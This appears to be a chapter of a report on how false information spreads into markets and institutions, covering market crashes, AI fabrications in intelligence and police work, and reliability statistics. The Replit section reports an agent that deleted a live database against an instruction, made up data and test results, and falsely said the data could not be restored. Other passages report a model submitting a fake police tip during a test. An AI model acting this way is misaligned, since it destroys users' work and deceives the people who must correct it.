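On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. By 2 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down 161 points, or about 1.5%, according to testimony from the SEC's chairman.

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, jointly prepared the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. At 2:32 p.m. that day, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

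That afternoon, fast trading firms were buying contracts and selling them to each other within seconds, so high volume did not mean, as it usually does, that there were plenty of buyers. In the last 14 seconds or so before the low, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The rising volume made the program sell faster. The volume figure was accurate, but it was no longer a good measure of how much selling the market could absorb.

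Futures fell by nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange paused futures trading for five seconds. The price started to rise almost immediately and was back at its earlier level by 2:55. The Dow, which had lost about 1,000 points, recovered nearly all of the sudden fall within about fifteen minutes.

The pause stopped the fall in futures, but some individual shares reached their worst prices after the futures had begun to recover. Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 a minute later. Prices as low as one cent came from stub quotes, which are offers that dealers place far from the market price because they must quote something, without expecting anyone to accept them. Once the real buyers had withdrawn, selling programs had nothing else to trade with.

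Andrei Kirilenko of the CFTC and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, the firms with the fastest programs, didn't trigger the crash but made it worse by the way they responded to the heavy selling. To test the view of most financial advisers that trading programs were to blame, they sorted the more than 15,000 accounts that traded E-minis that day into six types.

In 2015 the US government named another suspect in the crash, the London trader Navinder Sarao, and accused him of spoofing, which is placing orders without intending to trade in order to give others a false impression of supply or demand. If Sarao caused the crash, it did begin with false information. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, studied all the orders down to the millisecond and found it highly unlikely that he caused it. His orders were far from the current price, and order imbalances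 that far away had little or no relationship with later prices. Their data fit the official account better. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but the plea doesn't settle whether the crash would have happened without him.

The role of the five-second pause is also in some doubt. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC-SEC Report* (2010) attributes the rally to new orders that the pause gave traders time to enter. CME Group owns the exchange and so has an interest in this explanation, although the timing supports it.

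Aldrich and colleagues noticed another change at about the same time. Since around the start of the crash, reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been reaching the market later and later, so traders were looking at old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because the prices made no sense and returned when they knew why. The researchers call this idea preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery even if it wasn't sufficient.

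### How a six-year-old story became news

In December 2002, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that United Airlines' parent company had filed for bankruptcy. On Sunday 7 September 2008, the article appeared among the most-viewed business stories on a Florida newspaper's website, apparently with no date that tied it to 2002. A Google program found it there, and a *Washington Post* reporter interviewed in PBS's *United Airlines Tallies Damage From False Stock Report* said that Google gave the story the date of its own search. If so, the program filled a gap in a document with a plausible but false value, which resembles an AI hallucination.

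Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, describe what happened after an employee of a financial information company found the story on Monday:

| Time | Event | United's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The employee posts a summary on a Bloomberg service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price starts to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low | $3.00 |
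| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading in the share | about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

The full article gave United's share price as 97 cents, a clue that it was old, because the shares were trading at around $12. Traders who saw only the summary would have missed this. Similarly, errors in Singh and Pawar's experiment became harder to find once an agent had restated them.

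United's shares had recovered more than half of their loss before Nasdaq halted trading or the company's denial appeared. Some traders must have recognised the mistake, or at least thought $3 was too cheap.

The rest of the recovery was slow. United's shares closed 11.2% below the previous day's price, although the correction had been public for hours. Carvalho and colleagues used the stock market, an index of airline shares and the price of oil to estimate what United's price would have been without the false story. The shares returned to that level only on the seventh day. The model explains only about 40% of the variation in United's returns, so the exact day is uncertain, but the price was clearly too low for several days.

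Researchers tested several explanations for the delay, including growing concern about lenders in the week before Lehman Brothers collapsed, and found support for none of them. The Irish Times' *Fake news* (2026) suggests that investors may still act partly on a story after learning that it is false. That would fit the United case, but nobody has shown that it caused the delay.

The story also pushed down shares in four other large US airlines. They fell by between 26% and 32% at their lowest and closed 2.5% to 5.3% down.

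### Three false reports on social media

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) falsely reported that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. Hackers had taken over the account, and the US Department of Justice later attributed the post to a member of the Syrian Electronic Army (*Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*).

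By 1:10 the S&P 500 had fallen 0.8%, from about 1,576 to about 1,563, according to Foxman and Phillips in *Markets briefly plunge after AP's hacked Twitter account falsely reports White House*. The Associated Press (2013) issued a correction at 1:12. Oil prices and government bond yields also dipped and recovered, as one would expect if investors briefly believed the false tweet. International Business Times UK's *False Tweet Concerning White House Causes Brief Upheaval On Financial Markets* reports that the S&P 500 ended the day up 1.04%.

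The AI-generated picture of May 2023 had a much smaller effect. It showed black smoke beside a building supposedly near the Pentagon, and one of the accounts that spread it had a paid verification badge and a name resembling Bloomberg's. Shortly after 10 a.m. on 22 May, the Dow fell by about 80 points, roughly a quarter of 1%, in four minutes, then recovered within another three. The local fire department didn't deny the explosion until 10:27, after the market had recovered. Indexes move by a quarter of 1% on many quiet mornings, so some of this fall may have been a coincidence.

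The false report of 7 April 2025 sent share prices up. Shares had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs, and the S&P 500 was down as much as 4.7% that morning. When a television interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether Trump would consider a 90-day tariff pause, Hassett said only that the president would decide. Shortly after 10 a.m., posts on X claimed that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

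CNBC aired the claim, and Reuters reported it, citing CNBC. A trader who checked one report against the other would have found two respected news organisations in agreement, but neither had an independent source, which made this another common-cause failure.

Within minutes the S&P 500 was up 3.4% on the previous day's close. The White House called the report fake news within about half an hour. The index quickly lost most of the gain and closed 0.2% down. Two days later, Trump announced a real 90-day pause for most countries but not China, and the index rose 9.5%.

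### A price feed and the liquidations of October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges let customers trade with borrowed money in return for collateral. If the collateral's value falls too low, a program closes the customer's position, which traders call a liquidation. The program gets the collateral's value from a price feed.

Bitcoin's price fell on 10 October 2025 after accurate news that Trump had announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. It dropped from about $122,000 earlier in the day to about $105,000, and exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours. Many of these sales pushed prices down further and triggered more sales, as in the model of forced selling by indebted funds.

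On Binance, the largest exchange, the program also used some misleading prices. One popular form of collateral was USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar. Binance valued its customers' USDe at the price on its own exchange, which fell to about 65 cents while the token stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Large holders could still redeem it with the issuer for about its full value.

Suppose a customer had put up 10,000 of these tokens for a position that required at least $8,000 of collateral. At 65 cents, the program valued the tokens at $6,500 and closed the position. Less than an hour later, the price returned to a dollar and the tokens were worth about $10,000 again, but the customer no longer had the position.

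Binance paid about $283 million in compensation and changed how it valued such tokens. It says the token's steep fall began about 15 minutes after the wider market hit its low. If so, the false price added to some customers' losses but can't have caused the crash.

A second source of prices would have helped here, just as Hitomi's Sun sensor could have shown that the reported rotation was false. An exchange can compare its own price with prices elsewhere in a fraction of a second. But it also needs a rule for what to do when the prices differ, because during a real collapse the lowest price may be the first correct one.

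### Why prices recover when individual losses don't

| Event | Largest move | Time to correction | How much reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Airlines, 2008 | Down 76% | 19 minutes from the start of the fall to the denial | Closed 11.2% down; full recovery took about a week |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Futures down nearly 5% in the last 3.5 minutes | Price turned after a 5-second pause | Nearly all of the sudden fall within about 15 minutes |
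| Knight Capital, 2012 | More than 10% in 37 stocks | 45 minutes until the orders stopped | None of Knight's loss of over $460 million |
| AP hack, 2013 | S&P 500 down about 0.8% | 5 minutes | All, the same day |
| Pentagon image, 2023 | Dow down about 0.25% | About 20 minutes from the start of the fall to the denial | All, before the denial |
| Tariff report, 2025 | S&P 500 from 4.7% down to 3.4% up | Within about half an hour | Most within minutes; closed 0.2% down |
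| Crypto liquidations, 2025 | Bitcoin down about 14%; USDe down about 35% on Binance | Under an hour for USDe | USDe nearly all; Bitcoin roughly half within days |

A share price is what the latest buyer paid, so it can return to its old level as soon as people stop believing a false story, but sales made in the meantime still stand. Someone who sold 10,000 United shares at the low of $3 received $30,000 and would have needed about $112,500 to buy them back when trading resumed. Whoever bought those shares gained the difference.

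Investors can lose money on a false story they never read, because many of those who sell near the bottom don't decide to sell at that moment. Some have left a stop-loss order with their broker to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Others have borrowed money to invest, and their lender sells for them.

Borrowing can ruin a trader who turns out to be right. Someone who bought the S&P 500 at its peak after the false tariff report would have been down about 5% at the close on 8 April and up about 4% at the close the next day, when the real pause came. If they had put up only $4 of every $100 and borrowed the rest, they would have lost their whole stake before the pause.

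The totals in news reports are a poor guide to these losses. Daily Maverick reported Reuters' calculation that the false AP post briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500. That figure is the fall in share prices multiplied by the number of shares in existence, and most owners didn't sell any. United's shareholders also lost about $1.2 billion on paper. According to PBS, more than 15 million United shares changed hands within minutes. If the average price was $7.50, the sellers of 15 million shares received about $56 million less than they would have at the price when trading resumed.

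Exchanges can cancel trades, but they have to choose a cutoff. After the flash crash, they cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before it, so an investor who had sold at 55% below the earlier price bore the loss. CME Group called for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling or adjusting such trades. Without them, traders who buy during a crash can't be sure of keeping the shares, so they have a reason not to buy when buyers are most needed.

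### How much did algorithms drive?

The evidence that software drove the Knight event is conclusive, because the SEC order identifies the code and the server. The evidence is also strong for the crypto liquidations, which exchanges carry out automatically under their own rules.

The flash crash is harder to judge. Regulators have records of what each account traded, but Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts can't see the code of the programs involved. In slides on the CFTC research, *The Flash Crash* cites a June 2010 survey in which over 80% of US retail advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a main contributor to the volatility. The trading records show that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three previous trading days, which suggests that many of the advisers were wrong about what happened.

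The usual evidence that algorithms drove the market's fall after the AP hack is traders' opinion. Daily Maverick, for example, reports that some traders attributed the fall and the rebound to automatic trading. They may be right, since firms were already selling news feeds for computers in 2013. But a person can also read a one-line post and sell within three minutes, so the speed of the fall doesn't prove that machines were responsible.

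It is unclear whether people or programs set off the sharp fall in United's shares. It began four minutes after the summary appeared, which is slow for a program built to trade on news. Carvalho and colleagues cite a study by Lei and Li, who found that investors used an aggressive type of order that can take the available shares on several exchanges at once, but both people and programs can place such orders. The cases of the Pentagon picture and the tariff report are also unclear. Programs that read text could have reacted to the posts, but the timing is also consistent with people reading them.

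Researchers could learn much about whether people or programs started a sell-off by comparing the exact time of a false post with the time of the first unusual trades. A burst of selling within a tenth of a second of the post would have to come from programs. Investigators would still need account records to separate programs that read the post from those that reacted to the falling price. A false post needs to trigger selling only by the first group, because the second would respond to the price drop even without any news.

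### AI-written news in 2026

There is no documented instance of AI-written news moving a market in 2026. Two cases that year involved AI-written falsehoods about shares, but neither had a documented effect on prices.

In June, Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, reported that police in Sichuan had penalised an internet user surnamed Wang over an article of about 3,000 characters on the Chinese stock market. Wang had generated it with a language model and posted it to attract readers. It contained false claims about stamp duty and about letting investors resell shares on the day they buy them. The police held Wang responsible for these claims, though the model might well have invented some of them if asked for an exciting article about market rules.

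The other case was a fraud. In November, Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) reported that Christopher Woolcott had admitted forging documents and inventing identities, with guidance from ChatGPT, to promote a fake takeover of Touchstone Exploration. He owned nearly £70,000 of the company's shares and hoped to double their value.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. The false reports of 2008, 2013 and 2025 were public, so thousands of people could check them, but a fund's AI summary of a company's accounts usually stays inside the fund. If several funds sold because their summaries contained the same invented loss, the company's share price might fall by 1% in the morning and recover by the afternoon, and nobody outside the funds would have a reason to investigate.

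## Cases in which an AI's own fabrication travelled

The closest known case to a full cascade comes from the US military. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which CNN published in September, describes an intelligence report that circulated that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and US forces prepared to intercept it. Officials then discovered that an analyst had used AI to write the report and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

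### From a chatbot's answer to aircraft in the air

The CNN story, which nuclear-news (2026) reprinted in full, gives enough detail to trace the error through the five steps from a false output to a cascade.

First, an analyst at a special operations command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and came to the wrong conclusion about what was on board. CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

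The analyst accepted the answer, used AI again to turn it into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product. The false valve rating similarly looked more credible once a planner had typed it into the equipment database, and planted errors in Singh and Pawar's experiment became harder to find once an agent had restated them. The mix of sources may also have made the analyst's report more convincing, because a reader who learned that both public and secret information supported the claim might have thought that two sources agreed, when only the chatbot had combined them.

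In the fourth step, armed troops prepared to board the ship and military aircraft took off. The fifth would have been China's response, but just before the operation, officials looked into the intelligence behind the report and found the mistake.

People stopped this error by going back to material that the chatbot hadn't rewritten. CNN did not report what prompted them to look. If a rule requires such a review before any boarding, it would probably catch the next error too, but if one officer acted on a hunch, the military was lucky. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different tools and that there is no single standard for verifying their output.

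The officials also had time, because ships are slow and an interception takes hours to arrange, whereas an officer responding to a missile warning would have had only minutes.

### How close was it to a war?

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That may be too strong. American troops would have searched the ship and found that the report was wrong, but only after boarding a Chinese ship.

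Something similar happened in 1993 without AI. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but no fighting followed. The 2026 case looks more dangerous because in 1993 China had agreed to the inspection and the United States was not at war with Iran.

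The *Yinhe* incident also shows that analysts can make this mistake without AI. AI mostly lets them make it faster. One of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Some of the sources thought that AI put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and that young analysts were more likely to trust it uncritically.

The chatbot's exact error is harder to identify because CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. The manifest might have listed equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, in which case the chatbot drew a bad inference that a person might also have drawn. Or it might have listed no such equipment, and the chatbot made up the connection. Either would be a hallucination, because the claim was unsupported. But the remedy differs, since an analyst who compares the answer with the manifest would spot an invention much faster than a bad inference.

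### The evidence for the ship incident

The story is based on the accounts of four unnamed people. All four described the plans to intercept the ship, but only two described the boarding party, only two said that aircraft were in the air, and only one called the report "entirely false".

Later coverage adds little to CNN's report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) is a news agency story based on it. In China, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts reacting to it. A reader who counted outlets would overestimate the evidence, as traders may have done in April 2025 when CNBC and Reuters both carried the false tariff story.

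The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific didn't respond to CNN, and US Central Command didn't immediately respond to the news agency. None of them appears to have confirmed or denied the story since.

The main official reaction has come from three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. They also asked whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed. The senators cited "a public report" and wrote of "potential AI-hallucination", so their letter doesn't independently confirm the story. Still, Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and would be more likely than most to hear if the story were baseless, so his signature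 is weak evidence that it is true.

The same letter mentions a missile strike in Minab, Iran, and blames an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated map data. The strike hit a school in late February and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report in which investigators found two central failures: a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that didn't communicate with each other. In neither account did software invent anything, so the far deadlier of the two errors was not a hallucination. A check that only looked for invented statements would have missed it.

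### Three cases from police work

In October 2025, an AI fabrication contributed to a decision by a safety committee in Birmingham, England, to bar fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The police intelligence behind the ban mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. In January 2026 the chief constable told Parliament that the reference to this match came from Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, after telling MPs that it didn't come from AI.

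Nobody caught this error in time, although anyone could have done so in a minute by checking a list of fixtures. The match at Villa went ahead without the away fans. The fabrication came to light two months later, when MPs and journalists were already questioning the ban. The police case contained several other errors, so the committee might well have made the same decision without the one from Copilot.

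In the United States, a federal judge criticised immigration agents for using ChatGPT to write reports on their use of force. Fortune (2025) describes the concern that such reports misstate what happened, since official accounts differed from the agents' body-camera footage. One agent gave ChatGPT a brief description and some images and asked for a narrative. Such a report is meant to record what the officer saw and thought, which the model couldn't know. The criminologist Ian Adams told Fortune that "you're begging it to make up facts". A request to summarise valve records that don't contain the rating has the same flaw.

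The discrepancies were discovered because the cameras had recorded the events separately and a lawsuit gave a judge a reason to watch the footage. ChatGPT may not have caused them, since officers also wrote inaccurate reports before it existed.

No human wrote the fabrication in the third case. In July 2026, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an internal test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test* (2026) reports that the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators.

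A model that fills in a form during a test may be inventing sample data rather than making a claim it would maintain outside the test. The result would look the same to a detective. A false tip could waste days of work or, if it named someone, make an innocent person a suspect.

The spam flag worked here, but it is a weak safeguard. Spam filters typically classify messages by things like the sender and wording, and can't determine who committed a murder. A better-written tip might have got through, and a filter strict enough to stop it might also discard real ones.

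Anthropic's own monitoring was much slower. The company took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". In October it disclosed the case along with other unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension is a stronger barrier than the spam flag because it works no matter how convincing the text is.

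### A coding agent that misreported its own work

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from the startup Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

Lemkin said the agent had also filled a database with about 4,000 fictional people and given him false test results. Its most dangerous false statement came after the deletion, when it told him that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

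Lemkin stopped this one by testing the agent's claim instead of accepting it. If he had believed the agent and started again from nothing, a recoverable mistake could have become a permanent loss. This is a particular problem with agents, because owners often turn first to the system that made the error for an explanation. A log kept by separate software would have been a better source.

Replit's chief executive apologised and announced automatic separation of the development and live databases. Unlike Lemkin's instruction, this separation protects the live data even if the agent disobeys.

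### Moonwell and a price of $1.12

Moonwell is a cryptocurrency lender that runs on automatic programs. On 15 February 2026 it began using new code to value collateral, including cbETH, a token that represents ether held through the exchange Coinbase. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, or roughly $2,200. The new code should have multiplied 1.12 by ether's dollar price, but it skipped this step and valued the token at $1.12.

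A customer might, for example, have borrowed $1,000 against one cbETH. The program now valued that collateral at about a dollar, so it allowed anyone to repay a small part of the loan and take the token. Trading bots did this within minutes, paying about a dollar for a token worth $2,200. The customer lost the token but kept the $1,000, and had little reason to repay the rest of the loan. Across all its customers, Moonwell was left with about $1.8 million of debt that it couldn't expect to recover.

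The lender's risk manager quickly cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing, which kept people from borrowing more of it at the false price. But correcting the price required a vote that takes days, and the bots could act without waiting for it.

The code treated an amount of ether as an amount of dollars. Some news stories treated this as an AI failure because the public record of the code changes listed Claude as a co-author, but "hallucination" is the wrong word for it, since the figure of 1.12 was accurate. Human programmers also confuse units, as happened with the pound-seconds error that doomed Mars Climate Orbiter, and people reviewed and approved this change. Nobody compared the new price with the old one before it took effect, which matters more than how much of the faulty code Claude wrote. A rule that rejected any sudden fall of 99.95% would have stopped the error.

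Moonwell still shows what happens after a false value enters a system. It is the only one of these cases in which other programs reacted and made the damage worse, and the only one in which action followed the error almost immediately.

| Case | How far the error got | What stopped it or limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Aircraft in the air, troops preparing to board | Officials who checked the underlying intelligence |
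| Maccabi fans, 2025 | A ban on away fans, partly for other reasons | Nothing in time |
| Use-of-force reports, 2025 | Official records | Body cameras and a judge, afterwards |
| Philadelphia tip, 2026 | A police website | A spam flag, with some luck |
| Replit agent, 2025 | A deleted database and a false report that it was lost | A user who tried the restore function |
| Moonwell, 2026 (a bug, not a hallucination) | Automatic liquidations | A borrowing limit, after most of the damage |

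### The cases nobody hears about

Six cases are far too few to estimate how often fabrications travel, and they aren't a random sample, because a fabrication that nearly causes a clash with China is more likely to make the news than one that an analyst notices doesn't match the manifest and deletes. One of CNN's sources said that the ship case wasn't an isolated incident in the intelligence community, but gave no numbers.

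Suppose an agency's analysts write 100,000 reports a year with AI, and 1% contain a serious fabrication. If the agency catches 99.9% of those before anyone acts on them, one gets through, but if it catches 90%, 100 get through. A single news story about such a report would be consistent with either catch rate, since most of the 100 could stay secret.

Public collections of incidents also have this problem. The AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm from AI, has an entry from March 2026, based on two reports, about false or misleading output that a US Attorney's Office in North Carolina allegedly used. An opponent can look up the citations in a court filing because the filing is public, but nobody outside a nuclear plant can look up its valve ratings.

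Totals are rare, but some exist for other kinds of failure. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A similar search for invented figures would be harder because each figure would have to be checked for accuracy. But a company could check a random sample of a few hundred summaries.

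The record also leaves out errors that nobody recognises as an AI's, such as an invented valve rating that investigators mistake for a typing error.

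## What testing, redundancy and safety cases can prove

The known incidents are too few to show how often a fabrication causes harm. An organisation that wants to rely on an AI tool therefore has to gather its own evidence. The simplest way is to give the tool many tasks with known answers and count its mistakes. A tool that makes no mistakes in the test may still make some later, but statistics can put a limit on how many.

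### The rule of three

Suppose a tool fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

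*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 95% means that a tool with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The probability that a tool that passed is good enough can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how many bad tools people submit for testing.

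| Target | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 trials |
| One failure in 100,000 demands | 300,000 trials |
| One failure in a billion demands | 3 billion trials |
| One failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A demand is an occasion when a system has to work, such as a fault that requires a reactor to shut down. If the tool fails once during the test, testing it against the target of one failure in 100,000 demands takes about 474,000 trials instead of 300,000.

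Someone also has to know the right answer in every trial. At the pace of the two postgraduates in Fan and colleagues' study, checking 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

### Why testing can't reach the strictest targets

The billion-hour target comes from civil aviation and is less extreme than it sounds. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

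In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such targets. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

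Testers normally repair each fault they find, so the program improves during testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this improvement for six experimental programs to the point where each would meet the target. Finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Progress is slow because the faults that cause the most failures show up first, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also show how little a clean test tells someone who starts with no opinion about a program. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is

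*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

If the only evidence is that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Claiming much more than this requires other evidence, such as a simple design or long experience with similar products.

Systems that people use only occasionally are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to run would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of a million years. An AI that summarises a few procedures a day is such a system. It could produce 300,000 test summaries quickly, but people would still have to check them.

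Computers have also made simulated testing much cheaper since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this but point out that testers must then trust the simulator and the program that decides which answers are right. They reject the common reading that their earlier paper set one numerical limit for all software.

Targets have become stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, and the one for a later British reactor design at most once in a billion. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability with such testing.

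### When the model or its inputs change

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same. Butler and Finelli note that a changing rate would require even more testing, because testers would have to measure it at each point in time.

A new version of a language model may have a very different failure rate from the previous one, as the hallucination rates of successive Claude models showed. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. A plant that has tested one version 300,000 times can't assume that the result applies to the next.

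The test must also resemble real use. Suppose a model makes one error in a million summaries of clearly typed records and one in 1,000 summaries of faded scans. If only one test record in 1,000 is a faded scan, the model has a 55% chance of completing 300,000 trials without an error. In a plant where 30% of the records are faded scans, it would make about three errors in 10,000 summaries, 30 times the limit the test seemed to establish.

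The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes an AI-controlled drone that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the racetrack, human champions easily outperformed the AI.

A tester who asks a model the same 300 questions 1,000 times each gets 300,000 answers, but learns little about how the model will answer the questions that plant staff will ask.

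### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Redundancy seems to offer a way around the huge numbers of trials. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and are independent, they both miss only 1%. But the chance that both miss an error is really

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the second checker misses 60% of what the first missed, the result is 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%.

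Testing the checkers separately wouldn't reveal that they tend to miss the same errors. If the first checker misses 100 out of 1,000 errors, and the second misses 60 of those plus 40 that the first caught, each has a miss rate of 10%, the same as if their misses were independent.

Checkers can miss the same errors without copying each other because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one error in six is hard to spot, and each checker independently misses 60% of the hard errors and none of the easy ones. Each checker then misses 10% of all errors, and both miss the same 6% (0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 6).

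Testing cannot prove that two highly reliable programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. After 100 years of testing, engineers would most likely have seen no joint failure. If they concluded that the programs failed independently, they would underestimate the failure rate of a three-program voting system several hundredfold.

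### Programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the best-known test of independence, from the 1980s. Students at two US universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random cases.

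The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Some of the mistakes were misunderstandings that different people could easily share. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. More than one student allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

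Knight and Leveson measured how often programs failed on the same case, whether or not they gave the same wrong answer. They didn't measure how much a vote among the programs would help, and they wrote that their result might not extend to other problems. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

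In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Taking a majority vote within every possible group of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the groups never failed.

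Voting helped considerably, but far less than the usual calculation predicts. That calculation assumes that programs fail independently, in which case a vote among three programs that each fail 387 times in a million would fail less than once in a million cases.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Groups whose programs all came from the same model achieved less than 30%. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

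A second program is more useful when the system can switch to a safe state if the two programs' results differ. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which signals turned red whenever this happened. A plant could likewise hold back a summary if two models gave different ratings for a valve. But this check would miss an error that both models made, just as Ariane 5's identical backup unit did not protect against a fault in the software that both units ran.

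### When two language models agree

Agreement between language models is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set, with 349 models and mostly more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%.

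This 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which matters to anyone who treats a matching answer as confirmation. It is not the chance that a second model misses an error that the first one missed.

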